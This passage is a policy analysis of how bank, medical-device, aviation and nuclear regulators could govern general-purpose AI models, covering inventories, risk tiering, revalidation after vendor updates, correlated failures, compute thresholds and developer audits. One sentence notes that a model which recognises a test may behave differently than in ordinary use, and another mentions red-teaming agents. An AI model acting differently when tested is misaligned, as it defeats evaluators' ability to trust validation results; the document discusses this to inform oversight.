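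At the maintenance shop, mechanics have to follow the aircraft manufacturer's current instructions or another method acceptable to the FAA, even if a search tool shows them something else. The FAA might learn of the tool if the shop described it in its procedures, but it would be unlikely to learn of a new version. US airlines must report certain serious defects within 96 hours, but the report would describe a loose bolt, and the investigator might never ask how the mechanic had looked up the torque.

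The nuclear operator needs the NRC's approval only for changes that go beyond set limits, and software that sorts fault reports is unlikely to be part of the plant's safety analysis. However, NRC inspectors work at the plant and read these reports, so one of them might notice an urgent fault that was given a low priority. This is probably the best chance any of the four regulators has of finding the error, though the inspector would most likely treat it as the plant's mistake.

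The fault is also hard to see from inside one organisation. If each user puts 20 documents with footnoted tables through the model every week, each can expect one omission every five weeks, up from one every 50 weeks. Staff who catch it will take it for an ordinary slip. Across 1,000 such users, omissions rise from about 20 a week to 200, and anyone who collected all the reports would notice the increase almost at once.

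Only the developer can do that, but complaints reach the software companies first. US bank agencies can examine some companies that provide services to banks, and might find the same fault at several banks, but they would still not know about the hospital.

### What an inventory entry should record

A bank's model inventory is designed for models that each have one purpose, so one entry can describe both the model and its purpose. A general-purpose AI model can have many purposes. If a hospital uses one base model through three products for 12 tasks, its inventory could list one model, three products or 12 uses.

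| One entry per | The hospital can find | The hospital may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Everything that a bad update could affect | Which of the tasks could hurt a patient |
| Product | Whom to call when something breaks | Two products with the same fault |
| Use | What is at stake, and who is responsible | The base model behind the use |

The best approach is probably to give each use its own inventory entry, with fields for the product, the base model and its version. The hospital can then judge each use separately and still search for every use of the faulty version. The OCC's framework supports this. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may record what a system is allowed to do, who is allowed to invoke it and which data it can reach, and may link these limits in its inventory to the system's owner and provenance.

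In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve System economists writing in their own names, propose expanding the model inventory into a register of AI agents. The register would also list the components that agents share: the base model, the standing instructions, the definitions of the tools an agent can use, and the documents it searches. Changing any of these can change an agent's behaviour. For example, a hospital could keep the same base model for a year and still introduce an error by editing the standing instructions.

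An organisation's own inventory cannot show what other organisations depend on. The EU has a partial remedy for finance in its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which since January 2025 has required banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Authorities collect the registers to find suppliers that many firms rely on, and have designated the first "critical" ones, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The registers list contracts rather than model versions and cover only financial firms, but they show that regulators can assemble an inventory across firms.

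### Tiering without an intended use

All the tiering schemes described so far start from something with a known role, such as a pump or a lending model. A base model has no single role, so ranking it by the harm one failure would cause is not useful, because the failure could result in a bad birthday poem or a wrong drug dose.

The simplest fix is to rank each use. The OCC suggests classifying uses by their potential consequences, the authority the bank gives the system, and the degree of human oversight, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is a change for a bank supervisor, since SR 26-2 treats complexity as a source of risk. The OCC's approach is closer to the FDA's two factors, reliance and consequence.

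Nagaraj and Lee would rank agents by autonomy, reversibility and "blast radius", meaning how much an agent can reach when it fails. They measure autonomy by the number of steps that an agent takes between human checks. If each step has a chance *h* of a harmful action, and the steps are independent, then over *T* steps:

chance of at least one harmful action = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

With *h* at 0.1%, the chance is about 1% over ten steps and 39% over 500. A bank could therefore lower an agent's tier by having someone check its work more often, without changing the model.

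### Training compute as a threshold

Legislators who wanted to regulate the base model itself have mostly used computing power to decide which models to cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

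Wang and colleagues object that compute and model size are easy to measure but are poor proxies for many potential harms. They argue that a rule for every use of a model has to ignore the details that make each use risky, so it ends up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The footnote example supports them, because the hospital and the maintenance shop use the same model, trained with the same compute, but an omission has quite different consequences in each. More compute may even reduce this kind of harm, if larger models make fewer mistakes.

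A compute threshold is instead meant to identify developers whose models could have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet looked for. Illinois defines a "catastrophic risk" as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Compute is a reasonable first filter for models that could pose such a risk, because a developer knows the figure before anyone uses the model, and even before training ends.

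The EU's compute threshold is likely to become a worse filter over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold two years later with an eighth of the compute, well below the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, including how many business users the model has, which is a measure of exposure.

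The EU's AI Act uses consequence as well as the threshold, separately classing some uses of AI as high-risk, including judging whether a person is creditworthy. A bank's duties therefore depend on how it uses a model, while the developer's depend mainly on the model itself. Illinois has no such classification of uses, but it requires developers to publish the "intended uses" of each new frontier model. The term is familiar from medical devices, but a developer might satisfy the requirement with a phrase as vague as "general assistance".

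### Who can challenge the developer

Effective challenge assumes that the reviewer and the people who can change the model work in the same organisation. When a hospital uses a developer's base model, the hospital staff who know that a footnote matters must rely on the developer to correct how the model handles it.

| Outside party | What it knows best | What it can examine | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
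| Bank, hospital, airline or plant | Its own work | The outputs it receives | Its own use |
| Software company | Its product | Outputs across its customers, if they share them | Its own product |
| Sector regulator | The sector's hazards | The organisations it regulates | Uses in its sector, within its powers |
| Government testing institute | Dangerous abilities of AI models | What the developer agrees to share | Usually nothing |
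| Auditor under the Illinois act, from 2028 | Auditing and AI safety | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Nothing |

None of these parties combines competence, access and influence. A doctor would recognise a dangerous summary but cannot inspect the model. An institute such as Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model before release, but its staff mostly look for abilities that could cause catastrophes and wouldn't normally check discharge letters.

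Nagaraj and Lee see red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, as the equivalent of effective challenge for AI agents. They ask for the same three conditions as the 2011 guidance, including the authority to block deployment. They also advise red teams to look for the attacks that would be cheapest for a real attacker, since these are more likely than the worst imaginable attack. A bank could red-team its own agents. Its red team could stop the bank from using a model, but could not make the developer fix it.

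A practical fix is to divide the work. Each user challenges its own use of the model and keeps the right to stop, while the software company gathers its customers' objections and takes them to the developer. A company that spends millions of dollars a year on a base model has some influence over the developer, whereas a single hospital has very little. This depends on customers reporting small errors, but busy staff often just correct them.

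### Validating a model that changes

A validation report applies to the version the validators tested. Banks have always had to revalidate models after a significant change, but the bank's own staff usually made the change or installed it. A vendor can replace a base model overnight without changing the product's name.

Wang and colleagues add that tests of general-purpose AI are less informative than tests of task-specific models. Evaluators of a task-specific model have a clear target, know the range of inputs and can reproduce each other's results. Developers of general-purpose models mostly test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. A high score on these tests is weak evidence that the model will keep a footnote about kidney function.

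Validating the use lets an organisation recover some of what it has lost. The organisation fixes the version, the instructions and the role of the person who checks the output, then tests the combination on its own documents. Suppose the hospital keeps 300 records with footnoted tables and rejects any new version that drops two or more of the footnotes. If the omission rate has risen to 1%, the hospital will reject the version about 80% of the time. If the rate is still 0.1%, it will do so by mistake only about 4% of the time. The test works because somebody thought to include footnoted tables; the new version would easily pass a test on 300 plain-text records.

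Nagaraj and Lee would treat any vendor's update as a reason to validate again. This is sound advice, but it could be expensive. A hospital with 12 uses and four updates a year would have to run 48 validations annually. Tiering helps because low-risk uses could need only a short automatic test. Many developers let business customers stay on an older version temporarily so they can test the new one. Eventually the developer retires the old version, and a customer whose tests of the new one have failed must switch to another model or stop using AI for that purpose.

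The FDA has the most developed rule for planned changes. A device manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes to the software and how the company will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. This suits a manufacturer that retrains its own model. A manufacturer that builds on another company's base model would have to fix the model version in its contract, because otherwise an update could reach its customers before the manufacturer had tested it.

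Tests have another limit, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in ordinary use.

### Failures that do not average out

Nagaraj and Lee find that much of bank model risk management carries over to AI agents. In their comparison, the inventory and the separation of developers, risk staff and auditors transfer, while effective challenge and monitoring transfer in part. Diversification fails when agents share a base model.

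A simplified formula shows why. Suppose *K* users each face an uncertain loss with variance *σ*², and *ρ* is the correlation between any two users' losses:

variance of the average loss = *σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *K*]

If the losses are independent, *ρ* is zero, and the average loss of 100 users has a standard deviation only a tenth as large as that of one user's loss. If *ρ* is 0.25, the average's standard deviation is still about half as large, and adding another thousand users makes almost no difference. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. This matters to a regulator because patients can go elsewhere when one hospital's software fails, but not when every hospital's software fails at once.

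They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared part of the risk. A regulator or company has to limit dependence on any one base model beforehand, or make the most dangerous actions impossible. A hospital could, for instance, let the model draft drug orders but give it no way to send them.

The result is strongest where nobody can stop a harmful action in time. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if a reviewer can block some of these actions, prevention becomes partly replaceable. In the four-user example, a doctor, mechanic, loan officer or engineer can usually intervene before harm occurs. Nagaraj and Lee also use illustrative numbers in their simulations, and they treat the correlation between agents with the same base model as close to one. That seems too high for users with different tasks, since a fault in reading tables would hardly affect a hospital that used the model only to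 translate letters.

Using several base models would help less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents running on different models can still fail together if they defer to each other more under stress. A second base model must also be validated, and that model may be worse than the first.

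This research partly conflicts with the advice of Wang and colleagues, who want regulators to concentrate on uses and their effects. A regulator following this advice strictly would examine the bank's summaries and the hospital's summaries separately, and could miss the update that damaged both. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending attention to the whole chain of risk behind a use. A regulator could combine the two approaches by judging harm for each use and requiring developers to give notice of updates to their models and known faults in them. Giving notice is a much lighter duty than obtaining approval, and it would give each sector's regulator information to act on.

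### Outside audits of AI developers

Lawmakers and governments have begun to ask for outside review of developers, mostly to guard against catastrophic risks.

| Arrangement | What the developer must do | From when | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Have outside evaluators test its most capable models, with exceptions | Published July 2025 | No, but it is a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
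| Illinois act | Hire an independent auditor every year | January 2028 | Yes |
| White House accord | Hire an outside auditor | By 31 December 2026 | No |

The EU code requires developers to have their models assessed by outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is realistic, since few people outside the developers have the skills, but it weakens the duty most where outside expertise is scarcest. Most large Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

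Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the act, each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor must have relevant expertise and gets access to unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. A developer that fails to arrange the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

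The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as manufacturers do with Europe's notified bodies. It also redacts the report before sending it to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. A bank examiner, by contrast, can normally read a bank's internal audit reports in full. The Illinois General Assembly apparently expected the state to obtain some unredacted copies, because it exempted any the state holds from public records requests.

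A draft federal bill described by DLA Piper would go further on competence and independence by having the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit developers. Virginia has passed a law to study a similar system.

The White House accord has the nearest deadline. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check.

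An audit of this kind could establish whether a developer tests if its models would help with weapons, and whether it keeps its promises. It would probably not uncover the missing footnotes. Under the Illinois act, a developer must publish a new transparency report only for a "substantially modified" model, and it describes in its own framework how it decides which models qualify. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but a handful of wrong doses and bad loans would fall far short of the definition. The evidence would be in the complaints that customers had sent to the four software companies, which the act does not require the auditor to read.

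## Shared glossaries, horizontal laws and sector rules

A company that sells one AI product to a bank, a hospital, an airline and a nuclear plant has to explain it to four groups who mean different things by "model" and "validation". Governments have tried three ways to make this easier. Some publish shared glossaries. The EU has passed a horizontal law, which sets common requirements for many sectors. Britain and the nuclear regulators mostly keep separate rules for each sector and try to coordinate them.

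### The Treasury's AI Lexicon

In March 2024, the US Treasury identified the lack of common AI terms as a problem for financial firms, MeriTalk reported. On 19 February 2026, the Treasury released an AI Lexicon and a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. The two resources are meant to make communication clearer among lawyers, engineers and managers, and supervision more consistent, according to the department's announcement, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*.

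The Lexicon came from a partnership between an industry council of more than 70 organisations and a committee of 18 federal and state regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. The partners took definitions from standards, academic literature and government publications, and plan to update them as AI changes (Krieg DeVault's *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions*).

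One of the terms is "hallucination". Suppose a bank's contract requires a software company to report every hallucination within a day. The company counts only invented facts, while the bank also counts missing footnotes. A common definition could settle which of them is right, but not how many errors the bank should tolerate, who pays for them, or whether the bank should stop using the product.

The Lexicon is not binding. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) notes that the Lexicon does not control the meaning of regulations, supervisory statements or private contracts, and does not represent official Treasury views. The law firm still expects people to cite it as evidence of reasonable practice. Banks similarly came to treat SR 11-7 as a set of requirements.

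The more ambitious companion framework has 230 "control objectives". A bank first answers a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption, from "initial" to "embedded", and more objectives apply at each later stage. The framework ranks the institution, whereas SR 26-2 ranks each model. The framework also calls for a central AI inventory that includes AI in purchased products and AI tools that staff use without approval. SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI, so a bank that follows both would have a fuller inventory than one that follows only SR 26-2.

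### What a definition settles

The main international glossary is ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). It defines validation much as device engineers do, as confirming with objective evidence that something meets the requirements for a specific intended use. But it uses "validation data" in the machine-learning sense, to mean data for comparing candidate models. A developer could therefore follow the standard exactly without using any "validation data" to validate the system.

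"Model" causes more trouble, because what AI specialists call a system is often what bankers and nuclear engineers call a model.

| Source | What "model" covers |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, general term | A physical, mathematical or logical representation of something, such as a process or data |
| ISO/IEC 22989, machine-learning model | A mathematical construct that produces an inference or prediction from input data |
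| Sun and colleagues' proposal for neural networks | The trained parameters and the architecture |
| SR 11-7 | The inputs, the calculation and the reporting of results |
| Nuclear evaluation model | The programs, their inputs, the procedures around them and any analysis outside them |

The third row comes from *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* by Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), who searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term, but only 43 of an AI model. Most of the official definitions go back to work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and keep its ambiguities. They propose defining a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

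Fault can depend on the boundary between model and system. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because components they had added drew out the behaviour. Under the proposed definitions, if a hospital edits its standing instructions and its summaries get worse, the system has changed, but if the base model's developer retrains it, the model has changed. A regulator can use the definitions to identify which part changed, but still has to decide who must test the result.

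Even "AI" has no settled meaning. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* uses ISO's definition of AI as a field of research and development. One definition in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *AI Definitions & Concepts* describes AI as an artificial system that works under unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Cyber Glossary* gives each term a basic and an advanced definition. The other sectors could borrow its concept of an "adverse AI event", which covers harm and near misses even when nobody has attacked the system.

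Some glossary writers limit what they try to settle. In the first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, officials said they were not aiming for complete harmonisation and left out terms that legislators were still debating. This avoided prejudging the law, but it also excluded some of the terms that most needed agreement.

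### Tables that map one framework to another

Organisations can publish tables showing which parts of two frameworks correspond, instead of agreeing on shared terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls these tables "crosswalks" and publishes them for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. They match the framework's outcomes to parts of documents such as the OECD's AI recommendation.

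A crosswalk saves work when many frameworks overlap. Mapping eight frameworks directly to one another takes 28 tables (8 × 7 / 2), but only seven are needed if one of the eight serves as a hub. The Treasury's companion framework works partly this way. It follows NIST's structure, and according to KPMG, its references include the EU AI Act, SR 11-7 and Singapore's guidelines for financial firms.

The saving comes at the cost of accuracy. If a match between each framework and the hub preserves the meaning of 90% of the items, and the mismatches are independent, a reader who goes from one framework to another through the hub can rely on only about 81%. The four bank concepts show how meaning gets lost:

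| Bank concept | Nearest outcome in NIST's framework | What the match loses |
|---|---|---|
| Model inventory | The organisation has a way to inventory its AI systems | Models that are not AI |
| Tiering | The organisation prioritises risks by impact, likelihood and available resources | A class for each model |
| Independent validation | Independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers, take part in regular assessments | A decision on whether the model is fit for its use |
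| Effective challenge | Policies foster critical thinking and a safety-first mindset | The power to get a model changed |

The playbook that accompanies NIST's framework partly fills the gap in the last row of the table. It names effective challenge and describes it as a practice in which experts with authority and stature question important decisions. This description covers competence and influence but omits incentives, a condition that bank supervisors also dropped from their wording in 2026.

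Crosswalks also go out of date. The Treasury released its framework, which lists SR 11-7 as a reference, eight weeks before the bank agencies replaced SR 11-7 and narrowed their definition of a model. All three agencies belong to the committee of regulators involved. A bank that relied on the mapping in May would have been using guidance that no longer applied.

NIST seems aware that a general vocabulary may fit some sectors badly. In the outline of its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, it asks reviewers how its approach to testing, evaluation, verification and validation would fit practices in particular sectors.

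### The EU AI Act in aviation terms

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI in seven areas: risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly, because the European Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules on AI that serves as a safety component. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the technical content of those rules.

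On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA wanted a framework that would first serve the areas of aviation named in the Act and could later extend to others. According to *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article for the aviation training industry, a second proposal will connect this framework to existing aviation rules. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. EASA (2026) did not mention it when describing its recent work to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September.

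The framework translates broad legal duties into things an aviation engineer can check:

| Requirement in the AI Act | EASA's approach |
|---|---|
| Suitable, representative data | The data match a declared operational domain, and the training and test sets are independent |
| Human oversight | The person has a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system |
| Accuracy and robustness | Test evidence connects to the aircraft's or operation's safety assessment |
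| Control of feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale | No learning during operation; updates go through a controlled change process |

In the last row, EASA is stricter than the Act. A general law has to allow for a shopping website that learns from each customer, but an aircraft that changed its behaviour between flights would no longer match its certified design.

EASA also ranks AI by how much people hand over to it. The right-hand column gives invented examples.

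| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without involving a user or a decision | Sorts old weather reports for storage |
| 1 | Assists a person | Suggests a route around a storm |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Changes the route while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention | Flies the new route with no pilot watching |

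EASA told Halldale that how much assurance a system needs depends on its effect on safety as well as its level, and that it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function can be. In June, EASA (2026) extended its technical guidance to Level 3 in a draft for comment. But Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, said that EASA did not expect Level 2 systems to be approved before 2035.

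The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to the higher levels. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision makers, and warned against rules that might give AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings. EASA could reply that aircraft already act automatically in some situations and that its limits on criticality keep the early risks small. But the 737 MAX shows why pilots worry about a system that acts first and relies on them to correct it. The list of questions EASA offers other authorities does at least include the right one, which is whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

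EASA's approach to software tools is useful for general-purpose AI. EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if somebody independently verifies everything it produces. If people rely on its output for safety-related work without such a check, it should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. For example, an AI tool that searches repair manuals for a maintenance shop might not need qualification if mechanics always open the original page, but it should be qualified if they take the bolt torque from its summary.

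### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act before most of its high-risk requirements had taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards, and delays in setting up national authorities, as reasons why compliance had proved a heavier burden than expected. The new dates and routes differ by sector:

| Use of AI | How the high-risk requirements reach it | From |
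|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a person is creditworthy | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a medical device | Directly, alongside device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of a machine | Through new requirements in machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in aviation | Through aviation rules | When those rules take effect |

The final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI moved only machinery to the sector route, although the European Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the machinery change as contentious and made at short notice. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must write the AI Act's main high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation, along with duties on matters such as quality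 management and incident reporting. The amendments also apply the duty to take those requirements into account to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, without changing its authorities or certification procedures.

For the other products, including medical devices, the Commission can now limit a requirement of the AI Act where the product's own law already gives equal or better protection. This puts functional equivalence into legislation. Officials will have to decide, for instance, whether a device maker's existing risk management process does the same job as the one the AI Act requires. Comparing the wording would not be enough, because two laws can both require "risk management" while one covers only physical injury and the other also covers discrimination.

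The amendments also narrow the meaning of "safety component", which helps determine whether the AI in a product is high-risk. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) warns that changing a few words in a definition can substantially alter a law's reach, and this change is a good example. In the European Union, a component now has a safety function only if the purpose declared by its provider is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only assists users, improves performance or makes a service more efficient does not qualify.

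An infusion pump might have two AI features. One stops the flow when it detects an air bubble, so it has a safety function. The other predicts when the pump will need servicing. A provider could describe its purpose as service efficiency, but a hospital that relied on the prediction might skip an inspection and leave a patient with a failing pump. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* describes the exemption for assistance and optimisation as applying only if a failure would pose no health or safety risk. Much will depend on how authorities apply that condition, because the purpose a provider declares doesn't determine what happens when the software fails.

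### Separate regulators that coordinate

The nuclear regulators of the United States (NRC), Britain (ONR) and Canada (CNSC) took the third approach in their joint paper of September 2024. They state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the others may still do their own assessment. A company selling the same monitoring system in all three countries could therefore need three reviews, but a mistake by one regulator would not automatically spread to the others.

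The paper offers a shared way to sort AI systems into four regions:

| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3, such as help with designing a safety system | Region 4, such as control and protection algorithms |
| **Failure has little or no such effect** | Region 1 | Region 2 |

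An AI system rated only by its direct effects can fall in a low-risk region even though it indirectly affects reactor safety. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine, which is not itself a reactor safety system, and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often. Each of these shutdowns can also shut down the reactor, so the reactor's protection systems have to work more often than they should.

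The two axes resemble pairs of factors that other regulators use:

| Regulator | How bad a failure would be | How much people hand over |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, draft on drug development | Decision consequence | Model influence |
| Nuclear regulators | Significance of AI failure | Amount of AI autonomy |
| EASA | Effect on safety | AI level |

The agreement suggests that regulators can ask similar questions without sharing a glossary. But the last column includes two measures that can give different results, influence and autonomy. In the FDA's example of a drug trial, a prediction alone determines which participants may go home, so its influence is high. If a doctor signed each discharge without checking further, the system would have little autonomy on the nuclear regulators' chart, because a person formally acts. The nuclear regulators recognise that people may trust such a system completely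 and stop checking it, but their chart does not measure this.

The nuclear regulators and EASA also use "automation" differently. The nuclear regulators reserve it for systems that follow rules set in advance, such as one that shuts down a reactor at a fixed limit, and use "autonomy" for systems that respond to situations they were not programmed for. EASA calls its Level 3 "advanced automation", although an AI system at that level could well be autonomous in the nuclear sense. A supplier that told a nuclear inspector its product offered advanced automation might give false reassurance.

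Britain applies the sector approach to the whole economy. In a March 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. It did not create a new AI regulator. In 2025, after a change of governing party, the government still held that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. The PRA can therefore oversee a bank's AI under its model risk principles, and the nuclear regulator can oversee a plant's AI under the site licence.

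This uses each regulator's existing knowledge but preserves the gaps between them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, pointed out in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that some areas, such as recruitment, have no dedicated regulator with full oversight. Coordination is also patchy, since the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the regulators for competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct, but none of the specialist regulators for medicine, aviation or nuclear power.

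### Copying one sector or several

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before Sale* (2023) argued for learning mainly from medicine. It proposed that developers of high-risk foundation models should have to show a regulator that the models are safe before selling them, as makers of new drugs do, and that scrutiny should continue afterwards. The main attraction is that the developer has to produce the evidence. An FDA reviewer can refuse approval until the company answers a question, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, whereas a bank examiner has to find a problem.

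FDA-style approval is hard to apply to a base model because the FDA judges evidence against a declared use, such as lowering blood pressure, and a base model has no single declared use. No trial can show that a model is safe for everything its customers might do with it. The regulator could avoid this problem by approving the model against a short list of severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and leaving each use to its own sector, but that approval would do little about ordinary errors like the missing footnotes.

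A different advantage of bank supervision is that examiners keep returning to the same institution, which suits a developer that changes its models every few months. Its weakness is that enforcement depends mostly on financial harm, and a model that harms patients may cost its developer very little. Legislators could copy the continuing access and pair it with a different legal standard, but that combination would be new, and past success in banking would be only modest evidence that it would work.

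Other writers draw on several sectors, as Özcan does for risk thresholds. In *AI Frontiers* in 2025, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong framework for AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology that spreads as software, while inspectors can track nuclear material. They favoured practical rules for particular sectors. Their argument is about controlling weapons, so it is no reason to reject what reactor regulators know about common causes of failure.

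The argument for combining concepts from different sectors is that each sector has solved a different part of the problem. Banks have the model inventory, the FDA has the context of use, and nuclear operators have a test for many small risks added together. EASA similarly offers its own work as a source of common terms and questions rather than a model for others to copy unchanged.

However, a concept may stop working without its supporting arrangements. Ontario's hospitals adopted checklists from aviation without the training and inspections that pilots have, and saw no clear benefit. Borrowing from several sectors can also combine incompatible terms. A company that took "model risk" from both banking and the FDA could enter two ratings under the same heading, one that rises with a model's complexity and one that doesn't depend on it.

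NASA's risk matrix is the best evidence against this objection. Mechanical engineers used its two factors for a defined purpose in judging medical simulations, and the FDA then used them within a review it already controlled. Borrowing from several sectors therefore seems workable when each borrowed part has a defined purpose and somebody with the power to require its use. This is harder than copying one sector, because a regulator has to arrange both the purpose and the authority separately for each part.

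### The cost of agreeing too early

The AI Act shows the problems that can arise when legislators set common requirements before anyone has worked out how to meet them. Companies had legal deadlines but lacked the standards they needed to know what to build. The Commission proposed tying the new deadlines to when those standards became available. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan around but may come before the standards are ready.

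Three nuclear regulators, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, faced the same shortage and made a different choice. They thought specialised standards for AI in nuclear power were unlikely to be ready soon, and advised developers to start from existing nuclear standards and look for gaps. This avoids locking in a bad rule, but it leaves each applicant to work out its own answer, which favours large companies that can afford the analysis.

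Waiting has other drawbacks. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the AI Act, and might have started later or covered less without a horizontal law. A supplier that serves four sectors also has to pay to handle every difference between their vocabularies, and may pass that cost on to customers or leave the smallest market.

Early agreement is least risky for plain facts. A model's name, its version and the date of its last update mean the same to a bank examiner and an aircraft mechanic, so regulators could agree now on how companies should report them. "Validated" and "low risk" are judgements that depend on the use. If a shared form had a box marked "validated", a developer might tick it because the model had outperformed others on held-out data, and a hospital might think the model had been tested on patients' records. It would be safer to have developers report what they tested, on which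 version and data, and with what result.
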